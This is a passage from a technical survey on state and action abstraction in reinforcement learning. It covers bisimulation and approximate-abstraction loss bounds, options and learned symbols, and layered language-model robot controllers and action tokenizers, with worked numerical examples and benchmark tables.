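Bisimulation requires exact matches, so recent work has looked for weaker conditions that still preserve the best policy. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents each abstract state as a probability distribution over detailed states, instead of giving each detailed state a single label. Its condition is that weighted sums of these distributions can reproduce the outcome of every action in every state.

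For example, suppose some moves lead to the lobby, some lead to the yard, and some lead to each with probability one half. Exact matching treats these as three different outcomes, so it needs at least three groups. Zhao and colleagues' method needs only two abstract states, because the third outcome is a mixture of the other two.

This method saves computation but does not simplify what the robot has to observe, because the policy still chooses actions from the detailed states. Evaluating a policy exactly takes on the order of |S|³ operations with |S| detailed states, and about |U||S|² with a much smaller number |U| of abstract states. With 20,000 detailed states and 1,000 abstract ones, that is about 20 times fewer operations. The method also needs the transition probabilities in advance. If the condition fails, Zhao and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error and an algorithm that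 adjusts the policy and the abstract states together.

### When states are only nearly alike

In a real building, no two states are exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) therefore allows states to share a group if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. Assuming rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds how much the agent can lose by planning with the groups.

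1. Let e be the largest gap between a group's Q-value and the true Q* of a state in it. Averaging over the group adds an error of at most ε, and the error in the next state's value carries over with a discount. So e ≤ ε + γe, which gives e ≤ ε/(1 − γ).
2. The agent picks the action with the highest group value. That value can be too high by e, and the value of the truly best action can be too low by e. One decision therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
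3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step. If L is the total loss, then L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + γL, which gives

L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ), roughly the agent's horizon in steps, appears twice in the bound because a longer horizon lets errors build up in the values and gives the agent more chances to act on those errors. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.001.

| γ | Highest possible value | Bound on the loss | Bound as a share of the highest value |
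|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200% |

In the last row the bound guarantees nothing, since the agent cannot lose more than the highest possible value.

A designer who doesn't know Q* can compare rewards and transition probabilities instead, but Abel and colleagues get a much weaker bound for that case:

L ≤ 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³

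For 20,000 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 36,000, although no policy can earn more than 10. The bound depends on the number of states because the proof allows a separate error of ε in the probability of reaching each group.

The factor disappears if ε limits the total difference between the two probability distributions. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this measure to bound the error in a policy's predicted value. An error of ε in the transitions changes the expected next value by at most γε/(1 − γ), because no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Over time, these errors add up to at most γε/(1 − γ)², or 0.09 in the same example. This bounds prediction error, so it isn't directly comparable with the loss from choosing worse actions.

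All these bounds are worst-case. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that the bound on the loss per episode is tight up to a constant factor for the paper's own measure of how much the states in a group differ. A much better guarantee would therefore need more information about the problem.

### How much grouping saves in practice

Abel and colleagues tested their rule on five small problems with γ = 0.95, where the highest possible value is 20. They varied ε and measured how many groups remained and how much reward the resulting policy earned.

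In Upworld, a grid 10 cells high and 4 wide, the agent earns a reward only for reaching the top. All cells in a row have the same Q* values, so grouping the cells by row reduces the 40 states to 10 with ε = 0 and no loss. A wider grid of the same height would still need only 10 groups.

Taxi, in which the agent delivers passengers, had 626 states. The number of groups changed little until ε reached 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025, the number fell while the policy still earned the full value, but beyond 0.025 the value fell too. Abel and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to the task's goal, because the agent earns no reward once the groups lose information it needs to complete a delivery.

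In a random problem with 100 states, no two states had identical Q* values, so an ε of 0 merged nothing. Larger values of ε gradually reduced both the number of groups and the reward, because many policies were nearly as good as the best one.

At ε = 0.025, the bound on the loss is 2 × 0.025 / 0.05² = 20, which equals the highest possible value. The bound therefore guaranteed nothing for Taxi, although the actual loss at that setting was zero. It describes how errors grow, but it is a poor guide to choosing ε.

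The researchers solved each problem before grouping its states, so the experiments show how much grouping states can shrink a problem but not how much time it would save an agent.

### Fewer groups for larger tasks

A coarse grouping can also help an agent in situations it has never encountered. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies a version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent moves on an infinite grid and observes only whether its last move took it closer to the goal or further away. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and much further away in the test.

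The agent can find the goal in nearly the shortest time by sorting its histories of moves and answers into eight groups, one for each direction of movement. These groups work at any distance. If the agent instead stored an action for each position or each history, its training would be useless for most of the test.

Mustakim and Lehnert point out that an agent meets only finitely many of the infinitely many possible histories during training. It can learn to act well in all of them only if it sorts them into finitely many groups. Their bound on the test loss separates the error caused by merging different states from the error caused by limited data. Using fewer groups gives the agent more data for each one, but this helps overall only if the merged states are similar enough.

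This work is theoretical and leaves open how an agent should find such groups. Its error bound weights each state's error by how often the agent visits that state, whereas most earlier bounds used the largest error in any state. This weighting suits a grid without dangers, but in a building, a large error at a rarely visited staircase would barely affect the bound, even though the agent could fall there.

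### Learning the groups from images

A camera image with 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values, so there are far too many possible images for anyone to list which ones belong together. Designers instead train an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called a code. Images with the same code are effectively in the same group.

One way to train the encoder is to have it compress the image so that another network can reconstruct it. This keeps the position of the walls, but also the lighting, the posters and anything else that covers many pixels. A small battery light covers few pixels, so leaving it out increases the reconstruction error only slightly.

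Another way is self-prediction, in which additional networks predict the reward and the next code from the current code and the action. These two tasks match the two conditions of bisimulation. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) proves that an encoder that meets both conditions exactly groups states according to a bisimulation. This explains why self-prediction can find such groups without calculating how much two states differ in behaviour. The standard calculation takes a lot of computation because it has to find the best way to match the possible next states of one state with those of the other.

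The same paper gives general conditions under which value functions and safety properties carry over between the detailed states and the groups. These conditions require the encoder to preserve the dynamics exactly, but an encoder trained on limited data will usually preserve them only approximately.

Sparse rewards are a problem for self-prediction. If the encoder gives every image the same code, the next code is perfectly predictable, and the mistake can show up only as an error in predicting the reward. On a delivery trip with 1,200 wheel-speed decisions, a network that always predicts a reward of 0 has a mean squared error of 1/1,200, or about 0.0008. Before the first delivery or collision, its error is zero. With no reward in the data, a single group containing every state satisfies both conditions of bisimulation.

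The encoder can therefore discard the battery level long before the robot first runs out of power. Until the encoder learns to include it again, the policy can't learn to recharge in time, even if running out carries a large penalty.

Training targets that don't depend on the reward can prevent this. Abel describes methods that infer the hidden state from how the environment changes. One merges two states only if their incoming and outgoing transitions both match. These methods have guarantees on how much experience they need, but they assume that each image fully determines the hidden state, which is false if a locked door looks the same as an unlocked one.

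### Images compared with compact states

A compact state can make learning much more effective. The 2020 paper by Laskin, Srinivas and Abbeel that introduced the CURL encoder compares agents on six simulated control tasks, each scored from 0 to 1,000. The agents all used the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, but learned either from plain camera images or from a compact state with joint angles, speeds and similar quantities. On every task, after 500,000 steps, agents with the compact state scored above 750 and those with plain images scored below 450. The gap was largest on a walking task, where agents scored about 950 with the compact state and about 40 with images.

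CURL trains the encoder, without using the reward, to give similar codes to two random crops of the same image and different codes to different images. With this addition, image-based agents scored about 900 on the walking task. On a running task they scored about 520, while agents given the compact state scored about 800. The images contained nearly the same information as the compact state, so much of the original gap came from the difficulty of learning a good code from rewards alone.

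Policies can now perform simple manipulation using camera images. Those trained by Azimi and colleagues lifted a block reliably, and the ones that used joint commands also did so on the real arm. The policies also received the joint angles, so they did not have to infer the arm's state from pixels. The study did not include a policy that was given the block's exact position, so it does not show how much extra training the camera required.

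These comparisons leave out a drawback of compact states. On a real robot, someone has to build a system that estimates where the objects are, and the policy cannot correct for anything that system omits.

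## Choosing states that fit the high-level actions

The parcel robot may only need to know which room it is in to choose between "go to room B" and "go to room C". Knowing the room is not enough for "turn the handle", which works only if the robot's hand is within a few centimetres of the handle. States can also be more detailed than the actions require. If the designer adds the angles of the arm's seven joints, each rounded to one of ten values, five rooms become 50 million states, although the arm's pose doesn't affect which room the robot should visit next. A designer therefore can't choose options and groups of states independently.

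### Why a general-purpose robot needs abstraction

Konidaris argues that any robot meant for many tasks has to build its own small description of each one. The robot needs rich sensors and fine motor control to be able to play chess, juggle and drive, but learning each task at that level of detail is infeasible, and nobody can prepare a suitable description of every task in advance. People seem to build their own descriptions too, since nothing like chess appears in human evolutionary history.

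Deep networks that learned to play Atari games from raw pixels may have succeeded partly because they learned a state abstraction. In reply to the objection that nobody gave these networks abstract states, Konidaris points out that their layers turn the image into a new representation, and that the policy depends only on the last layer. This reply doesn't cover actions, because the Atari programs started with a short list of joystick moves.

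A robot that builds its states before its options may end up with states that no option can connect. Suppose it groups all corridor positions into one state, but a locked door divides the corridor. An option for going from "corridor" to "room B" would have to work on both sides of the door, and no policy can do that. If the robot starts with its options, it can build states around what they do, but the states then depend on having good options.

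*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) starts with the options. In its opening example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock in a small grid, a large grid or the real world. Once the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, all three versions need only four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, is next to the lock, holds the key, and has opened the lock. The skills are much harder to build in the real world, but the planning problem is the same.

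### Building symbols from two options

To check whether a plan will work, a planner needs only to know where each option can start and where it may end. Let I₁ and I₂ be the initiation sets of options o₁ and o₂, and let Im(Z, o₁) be the set of states where o₁ may end if it starts somewhere in the set Z. The robot is certain to be able to run o₁ and then o₂ from Z exactly when

Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I₂

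where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". Each further option adds one more condition. Any correct test must be equivalent to this one, so the planner can ignore every difference between states that never affects these conditions.

In this construction, a symbol is a name for a set of states, together with a test for whether the current state belongs to it. Take two options in a corridor with one closed door:

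- "Go to door" can start anywhere in the corridor. It stops 0.4 to 0.6 metres from the door and doesn't move the door.
- "Open door" can start 0.3 to 0.7 metres from a closed door. It opens the door to at least 80 degrees and leaves the robot where it is.

The symbols and rules follow in three steps.

1. List what each option changes. "Go to door" changes the robot's position, and "open door" changes the door's angle. Neither option changes or depends on the lighting, so the lighting needs no symbol.
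2. Name the sets of states that the options produce. This gives AtDoor (0.4 to 0.6 metres away) and DoorOpen (at least 80 degrees). The starting situation adds DoorClosed.
3. Compare the sets. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 lies inside the range from 0.3 to 0.7, so "open door" can start whenever AtDoor and DoorClosed are true. It makes DoorOpen true and DoorClosed false. AtDoor stays true because the robot hasn't moved.

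The planner can now find the plan "go to door, open door" from the names alone, without any distances or angles.

Konidaris and colleagues tried this in a simulated playroom with 33 measurements and 20 options. With hand-written sets, the construction produced 20 symbols. A standard planner then found a 13-option plan in 2.8 milliseconds, while a simple search directly on the sets took 3.2 seconds, partly because the standard planner uses a better search method.

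The test is strict, however, so small errors in the sets can rule out good plans. In the playroom, the hand had to be within 0.05 units of a button to press it, and the option for moving the hand stopped within that same distance. A classifier trained on examples put one of the limits for pressing at about 0.046, which is enough of an error for a workable plan to be judged impossible.

Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. Suppose "go to door" stops anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 metres away, with all distances equally likely. "Open door" can then start with probability 0.75. The planner multiplies these probabilities along the plan and adds up the expected rewards.

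### When the outcome depends on the start

Now suppose the corridor has two doors and "go to door" heads for the nearer one. The robot can open door A, but door B needs a key card. The option ends at A from the left half of the corridor and at B from the right half. If the planner stores a single set of end states, that set contains both doors, so "go to door, open door" fails the strict test everywhere. If the planner uses probabilities instead and starting positions are evenly spread, it estimates a 50% chance of success everywhere, although the true chance is 100% in the left half and 0% in the right.

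Splitting the option by its starting states fixes this. "Go to door from the left half" always ends at A, and "go to door from the right half" always ends at B. The planner then needs separate states for the two halves of the corridor, but only because of how this option behaves. Splitting doesn't help with an option such as "drive two metres forward", which ends somewhere different from every starting position.

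In a computer game with nine options, a program learned such splits from 4,000 option executions and produced 39 split options. A planner then took 0.18 seconds to plan how to fetch the treasure and return, which requires at least 42 option executions and about 3,800 primitive actions.

### A robot that learned its own symbols

Konidaris and colleagues also tested the method on a two-armed robot that moved a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. The robot had ready-made skills for driving, opening and closing the containers, turning a light switch, and handling the bottle. It compressed its depth images, map position and joint angles into 30 numbers, and learned 12 rules from 167 skill executions. One of the learned symbols meant that the cupboard was open, although nobody had given the robot that category.

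The planner solved each of two test problems in about 5 milliseconds. To move the bottle to the cupboard, the robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off a light that interfered with its vision, and opened the cupboard before going back for the bottle. It couldn't open the cupboard while holding the bottle, and the open door would have blocked the light switch.

The robot had a lot of help. The researchers chose its training actions by hand, and printed tags indicated when most skills could start. The method also assumes that the robot observes the whole state, so the researchers added a memory for objects behind closed doors. Some of the learned rules were wrong. One gave switching on the light a 14% chance of failure because of learning errors rather than an unreliable switch.

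*Learning Portable Representations* criticises the method because its symbols apply only to the task in which the robot learned them. "At the cupboard", for example, is a region on the map of one room. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) uses neural networks to build an abstract MDP for a given set of skills, with a bound on the value lost by planning in it. The tests used simulated mazes and a pinball game.

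### Matching states by renaming actions

A robot is in an empty room five cells wide and four cells deep, with a charger in the middle of the far wall. The problem it faces two cells left of the centre line is the mirror image of the one it faces two cells right. Bisimulation treats these two states as different because it compares the outcomes of the same action, and "move right" brings the robot closer to the centre line only from the left.

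An MDP homomorphism can merge them because it also renames the actions. It has a map f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map gₛ from actions to abstract actions. Two conditions must hold for every state s and action a:

- the reward for a in s equals the abstract reward for gₛ(a) in f(s)
- the probability of reaching each group of states is the same for both

In the room, f folds the right half onto the left, which leaves 12 states instead of 20. The abstract actions are "inward", "outward", "forward" and "back". "Inward" means "move right" in the left half and "move left" in the right half. A policy for the folded room works in the whole room, but the robot still has to observe which half it is in to translate "inward" and "outward" into moves. If only one half has a staircase, the two halves no longer match exactly.

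*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left foot is on the ground, and the left leg when the right foot is. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends homomorphisms to a version of options and proves that an optimal policy for the abstract problem still gives an optimal policy for the original.

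### Conditions for keeping a near-optimal policy

An agent that can use only abstract states and options may have no good policy available. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, give conditions that prevent this. They divide the states into groups, such as the rooms of a building. Every group has at least one option, which can start anywhere in the group and ends when the agent leaves it. The high-level policy chooses an option using only the current group, but the option's own policy still uses the detailed state.

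The simplest condition is that every group has an option that is nearly as good as the best behaviour from every state in the group. More exactly, running this option until the robot leaves the group and acting perfectly afterwards must be worth at most ε less than acting perfectly throughout. The total loss L is then at most ε plus the discounted loss after leaving. Since leaving takes at least one step, L ≤ ε + γL, which gives

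L ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1. If every option ran for at least 20 steps, the same argument would lower this bound to ε/(1 − γ²⁰), or about 0.0055, because the robot would have fewer chances to choose badly.

The paper has three other conditions, summarised here with their bounds. |S| is the number of detailed states and Rmax is the largest reward.

| Condition | Bound on the loss |
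|---|---|
| One option per group matches the best option's reward within ε_R and its discounted end-state probabilities within ε_T | (ε_R + \|S\| ε_T Rmax)/(1 − γ) |
| One option per group matches the best option's probability of ending in each state after each number of steps, within τ (only for tasks that reward reaching a goal) | τγ\|S\|/(1 − γ)² |
| The options always give an approximate homomorphism, with reward error ε_r and transition error ε_p | 2(ε_r + γ Rmax ε_p / (2(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) |

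Like the earlier bound for states with similar rewards and transitions, the bounds that contain |S| guarantee little in large problems.

In a summary of the work, Abel points out that the quality of the grouping doesn't directly affect the loss bound, because the options determine which policies the agent can represent. But the grouping may determine how hard the options are to learn. For example, if the whole building is one group, a single option has to solve the entire task.

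The results extend to hierarchies with several levels if neighbouring levels can represent similar values and similarly good policies, but the bound on the loss grows with the number of levels. The results apply only to finite problems and exclude options that depend on history, such as one that stops after a time limit. Checking the conditions requires knowing something about the best policy, as it does for the grouping rules based on Q*.

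### Longer skills need less detail

If a planner has separate skills for lining up the gripper and for grasping, its states must include whether the gripper is lined up. They can leave this out if the planner's only skill does both in sequence. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) formalizes this idea as a theorem. It applies the two conditions of bisimulation to skills instead of primitive actions, and discounts the rewards and end-state probabilities over the time each skill takes. It also requires the same skills to be available in every state of a group.

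They prove that if a grouping meets these conditions for a set of skills, it also meets them for chains of those skills. The coarsest valid grouping for the chains is therefore at least as coarse as the one for the single skills. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any states will merge, and it doesn't cover longer skills that aren't chains of the shorter ones.

Huang and colleagues then trained a model that learns skills, abstract states and predictions together from recorded data. They varied the skill length from 5 to 20 steps and limited how much information the abstract state could carry. In simulated mazes, planning worked about equally well with all skill lengths when the state could carry a lot of information. As they tightened the limit, planning failed first with the shortest skills and last with the longest.

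They also examined which details the abstract states kept when a simulated four-legged "ant" moved through a maze. With 20-step skills, one model's states carried at most about 56 bits and predicted the ant's position with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. With 5-step skills, another model's states carried up to about 121 bits but predicted position less accurately, with an R² of 0.90. The states for the longer skills left out more detail about joint angles and speeds, which the low-level policy could still observe directly.

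The next table gives success rates in percent on harder tasks. HIQL is the best of six comparison methods that don't learn a model of the environment. It has one policy that proposes subgoals and another that reaches them. ALPS learns a model, and its full version also searches a graph of subgoals for the shortest route.

| Task | Huang and colleagues | HIQL | ALPS without graph | ALPS with graph |
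|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 77 | 96 | 57 | 97 |
| Ant, large maze | 49 | 91 | 29 | 93 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 45 | 89 | 26 | 89 |
| Point, medium maze | 95 | 79 | 30 | 82 |
| Point, large maze | 69 | 58 | 21 | 80 |
| Moving a cube | 25 | 15 | – | – |

The new method beat the version of ALPS without a graph in all five mazes, but the graph gave ALPS a large advantage in four of them. Even with suitable abstract states, an agent evidently still needs a good way to search over long distances. On the cube task, another of the six comparison methods reached 68%.

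### Trading detail against reward

The methods above look for a grouping that meets a fixed condition. Rosas instead lets the amount of detail grow during learning, by minimising

(bits kept about the state) + λ × (bits kept about the action) + β × (average error)

The error measures how much each state-action pair differs from the abstract pair that represents it, both in reward and in effect on future value. A larger β gives a more detailed abstraction. A large λ favours discarding information about actions. Like a homomorphism, the method can match different actions in different states.

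Rosas proves that the error in the agent's values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

Suppose the abstraction error is 0.5. Reducing the learning error from 5 to 0.5 lowers the sum of the two errors from 5.5 to 1, but eliminating the remaining learning error would lower it by only another 0.5. The method therefore starts with a coarse abstraction and increases β once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

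Rosas tested this on three small problems: the four rooms, Taxi, and DoorKey, where an agent needs a key to get through a door. The table shows how much of the original problem each abstraction kept, measured as an effective number of state-action pairs. The adaptive figures are for the first abstraction that gave an optimal policy.

| Task | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Adaptive method | Adaptive, states only | Adaptive, actions only |
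|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 100% | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 100% | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey | 100% | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

Most of the saving came from merging positions in the four rooms and from merging actions in Taxi, because picking up or dropping off a passenger in Taxi matters only in a few places. The comparison favours the adaptive method because bisimulation and homomorphisms preserve the values of all actions, while the adaptive method only had to produce an optimal policy.

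In another test, an agent had to keep a ring of computers running by rebooting one at a time. As the ring grew, the agent could discard a larger share of the information and still earn 99% of the full return. The abstract states mostly recorded local patterns of failure, such as how many neighbouring computers were down.

All these problems were small enough to list every state and action, and the method needs an estimate of how much state-action pairs differ before it can compress them. For larger problems, Rosas suggests estimating the errors from experience. Rosas also suggests combining the method with options so that it can compress sequences of actions too.

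## Robots with a language model above and fast controllers below

A humanoid robot told to "clear the table" has to find the dishes, choose where each one goes and keep its balance while carrying them. Large language models contain a lot of knowledge about dishes and tables, but they are too slow to compute every motor command. Many robots therefore combine a large model that runs a few times per second with smaller networks that run much faster.

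SayCan (2022) was an early form of this design. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the systems in which a language model writes the plan and low-level controllers carry it out. SayCan had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge. For each skill, the language model estimated how useful it would be as the next step, and a learned value function estimated how likely it was to succeed from the current state. The robot multiplied the two estimates and ran the skill with the highest product. Suppose "pick up the plate" scores 0.6 for usefulness but 0.1 for success, because the plate is out of reach, and "go to the table" scores 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the table first.

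### From an instruction to the motors

The robot company Figure describes three layers in *Introducing Helix 02* (2026). The table shows what each layer receives and produces.

| Layer | Input | Output | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Instruction, camera images | A learned vector (a list of numbers) | 7–9 in the first Helix |
| System 1 | The vector, head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, joint positions | A target for every joint | 200 |
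| System 0 | System 1's targets, joint state, movement of the body | A command for every actuator | 1,000 |

The rate for System 2 comes from Figure's *Helix* (2025), which describes an earlier version that controlled only the upper body. In that version, System 2 was a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and System 1 had 80 million. System 0, which Figure added in 2026, has 10 million.

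When someone says "clear the table", only System 2 receives the sentence. It combines the words with the camera images and outputs a vector. The vector may correspond to a step such as Figure's example "carry the bowls to the counter", but System 1 doesn't receive that step in words. System 1 uses the vector and its own sensors to compute targets for the legs, torso, head, arms and fingers. System 0 turns these targets into actuator commands while keeping the robot upright.

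In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. If System 2 still runs about eight times per second, it produces about 1,900 vectors in that time, while System 1 produces 48,000 sets of joint targets and System 0 produces 240,000 sets of commands. An average action takes about four seconds, during which System 1 produces nearly 800 sets of joint targets.

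System 1 uses each vector for about 25 steps, but it reads new sensor data in the meantime. If someone nudges a bowl, System 1 can correct the reach before the next vector arrives. A new instruction affects System 1 only through the next vector from System 2. In the first Helix, Figure trained System 1 on vectors computed from slightly old images, with a delay that matched the real robot's, so that it wouldn't learn to rely on fresher information than it gets in use.

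The first Helix also output an estimate of how much of the current task was complete, which made it easier to run one behaviour after another. This estimate served the same purpose as an option's termination function.

System 0 coordinates the whole body, while a spring-and-damper controller treats each joint separately. Figure trained System 0 in simulation to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

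The dishwasher video shows that the layers can work together for several minutes, but not how reliably. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. Figure published better evidence for its next model, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), describes tests in 30 homes new to the robot. The robot had to tidy away toys, make a bed or fold a towel, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. It completed 56% of the tasks, compared with 9% for the same network without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour. This comparison measures the effect of the pretraining data, so it does not show how much the layers contribute. Helix 2.5 also started from random weights, whereas Helix 02 started from a ready-made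 vision-language model.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which an upper model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks lasting several minutes, tracks progress and tries to correct failed steps. A separate vision-language-action model turns each step into motor commands. In the previous version, according to Google DeepMind (2025), the upper model sent the lower one an instruction in ordinary language for each step.

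### What one layer can pass to the next

Zhong and colleagues use the term "action token" for anything that one part of such a system passes to the next. They distinguish eight kinds: language descriptions, code, affordances (such as the place to grip a handle), trajectories, goal states, latent representations, raw actions and reasoning. Four of these show the main trade-offs.

| What the upper layer passes down | What it expresses well | What it leaves out | Can people read it? | Can the layers be trained together? |
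|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Which objects to use and in what order | Exact positions, speed and force | Yes | Not by ordinary gradients, because words are discrete |
| Waypoint or trajectory | Where the hand or robot should go | The purpose, and what to do if an object moves | Yes, if drawn on the camera image | Yes, if both layers are neural networks |
| Goal image | The final arrangement of objects | How to get there, and which details matter | Yes | In principle, but generating images takes a lot of computation |
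| Learned vector | Whatever training made useful | Depends on its size and the training data | No | Yes |

When the layers communicate in sentences, it is easy to replace one of them. Hansen and Xu write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model can hand over execution to any lower-level vision-language-action model. Figure's vector works only with a System 1 that learned to use it. A person can also read "pick up the blue cup" and correct it before the robot moves, which is impossible with a list of unlabelled numbers. A classifier might recover part of the numbers' meaning, as one did for the hidden subgoals in the models of Kobayashi and colleagues.

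A vector lets the two layers learn together. When System 1 makes an error, the training algorithm can calculate how a slight change to each number in the vector would have reduced the error, and adjust System 2 accordingly. Figure trained the first Helix this way on about 500 hours of demonstrations. The calculation doesn't work through a sentence, because "cup" can't be changed into "plate" in small steps. An upper layer that outputs sentences can still learn from labelled plans or by trial and error.

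Training all the parts together can also cause problems. The Astribot Team (2025) warns in *Mind to Hand* that training a vision-language model to output continuous commands is often unstable and can weaken its understanding of instructions. One remedy is to train the large model on discrete commands and have a separate network produce the continuous ones, while blocking that network's error signal from reaching the large model.

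A goal image works well when the result matters more than the movement. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) measured how much images and movement each reveal about verbs, using 27,271 recordings of a real robot arm with instructions written by people. They trained classifiers to identify the verb in each instruction from the arm's movement, from the first and last camera images, or from both. Adding the images to the movement gave 0.282 bits more information about the verb, while adding the movement to the images gave 0.059 bits more. An image of a folded cloth almost fully conveys "fold". But "move" and "put" can end in similar scenes, and these two verbs accounted for about two thirds of the information that only the movement provided.

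Zhong and colleagues expect future robots to combine several kinds of token. They favour language and code for long plans, and predicted images, trajectories and affordances for the layers below. In the longer term, they expect the lower layers to go straight from a subtask to raw actions, but current systems lack the data to do this well.

### Turning commands into tokens

A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, one after another. For it to control a robot directly, the designer needs a tokenizer, which converts continuous commands into tokens for training and converts the model's tokens back into commands.

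The simplest method is binning. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation*, describe the version in OpenVLA, a widely used open model:

1. For each number in a command, find the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles in the training data.
2. Rescale this range to run from −1 to 1, and clip anything outside it.
3. Divide the range into 256 equal bins, and give each bin a token.

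Suppose the hand's sideways movement per step usually lies between −20 and 20 millimetres. A movement of 5 millimetres becomes 0.25 and falls into the 161st bin. The centre of that bin corresponds to 5.08 millimetres, so the rounding error is only 0.08 millimetres. The drawback is that a chunk of 16 commands with seven numbers each needs 112 tokens. If the model takes 10 milliseconds per token, the robot waits over a second for the chunk.

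FAST, a common compression method, relies on most movements being smooth. It uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite the course of each number over the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth movement contains little of the fast waves, so rounding sets many of their coefficients to zero. FAST then gives each frequent combination of the remaining values its own token, much as text tokenizers do for common groups of letters.

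Other tokenizers learn a codebook, which is a list of vectors. An encoder network turns the chunk into a vector, and the tokenizer replaces this vector with the nearest entry in the codebook. A second codebook can approximate the remaining error, a third the error after that, and so on. The tokenizers of Li, Jangir and colleagues use seven codebooks of 256 entries each for a chunk of eight commands. Each chunk becomes seven tokens, or 56 bits, whereas binning would need 56 tokens, or 448 bits.

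Compression makes a wrong token more harmful. With binning, one wrong token changes one number at one moment, but with the other methods it can change the whole chunk. The Astribot Team notes that FAST may produce token sequences that do not decode into a valid movement. The team's own tokenizer avoids this by choosing from a library of short movements, so every token stands for a movement the robot can perform.

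π₀.₅, from Physical Intelligence, first learns from tokens and later gets an additional network that outputs continuous commands. NVIDIA's GR00T models also output continuous commands, which avoids rounding the commands and having to generate tokens one at a time.

### Matched tests of tokenizers

*ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with six tokenizers, using the same demonstrations, training budget and chunk length of eight commands each time. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera position, lighting, wording, object layout and other conditions in ways the policies had not encountered in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

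| Tokenizer | Type | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Plus, camera changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionPiece | Learned codebook | 94.8 | 68.8 | 45.1 |
| ActionCodec | Learned codebook | 93.7 | 64.2 | 33.3 |
| FAST | Compression | 92.1 | 64.3 | 33.8 |
| FASTerVQ | Learned codebook | 91.3 | 62.6 | 39.0 |
| Standard codebook | Learned codebook | 90.9 | 60.4 | 31.5 |
| OAT | Learned encoder with fixed rounding | 86.1 | 60.7 | 32.2 |

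ActionPiece is the researchers' own method. Its lead on LIBERO is small enough to be chance, with 2,000 trials per tokenizer. Its 4.5-point lead on LIBERO-Plus, with 10,030 trials, is too large to be chance. However, all policies used the same random seed, so the test does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

ActionPiece tries to preserve small differences between similar movements. Suppose one demonstration moves the hand 10 centimetres to reach a cup, and another moves it 11 because the cup is further away. If the tokenizer turns both into 10.5, each error is only half a centimetre, but the adjustment for the cup's position is lost. Even a policy that always predicts the right token will then miss if the gripper needs to be accurate to within a few millimetres. ActionPiece therefore adds a penalty during training when similar movements end up further apart than less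 similar ones. Adding two penalties of this kind to training with the standard codebook raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 60.4% to 68.8%.

Li, Jangir and colleagues found a much larger effect with a smaller model and four simulated tasks. Their tokenizer, SALT, learns a codebook under the requirement that a frozen language model can reconstruct the instruction from the codes. Policies using SALT succeeded in 71.9% of 96 trials, compared with 42.7% for the same codebook design without this requirement and 31.2% for FAST. SALT reproduced the movements slightly less accurately than the plain codebook (average errors of 0.088 and 0.080), so reproduction accuracy cannot explain its advantage.

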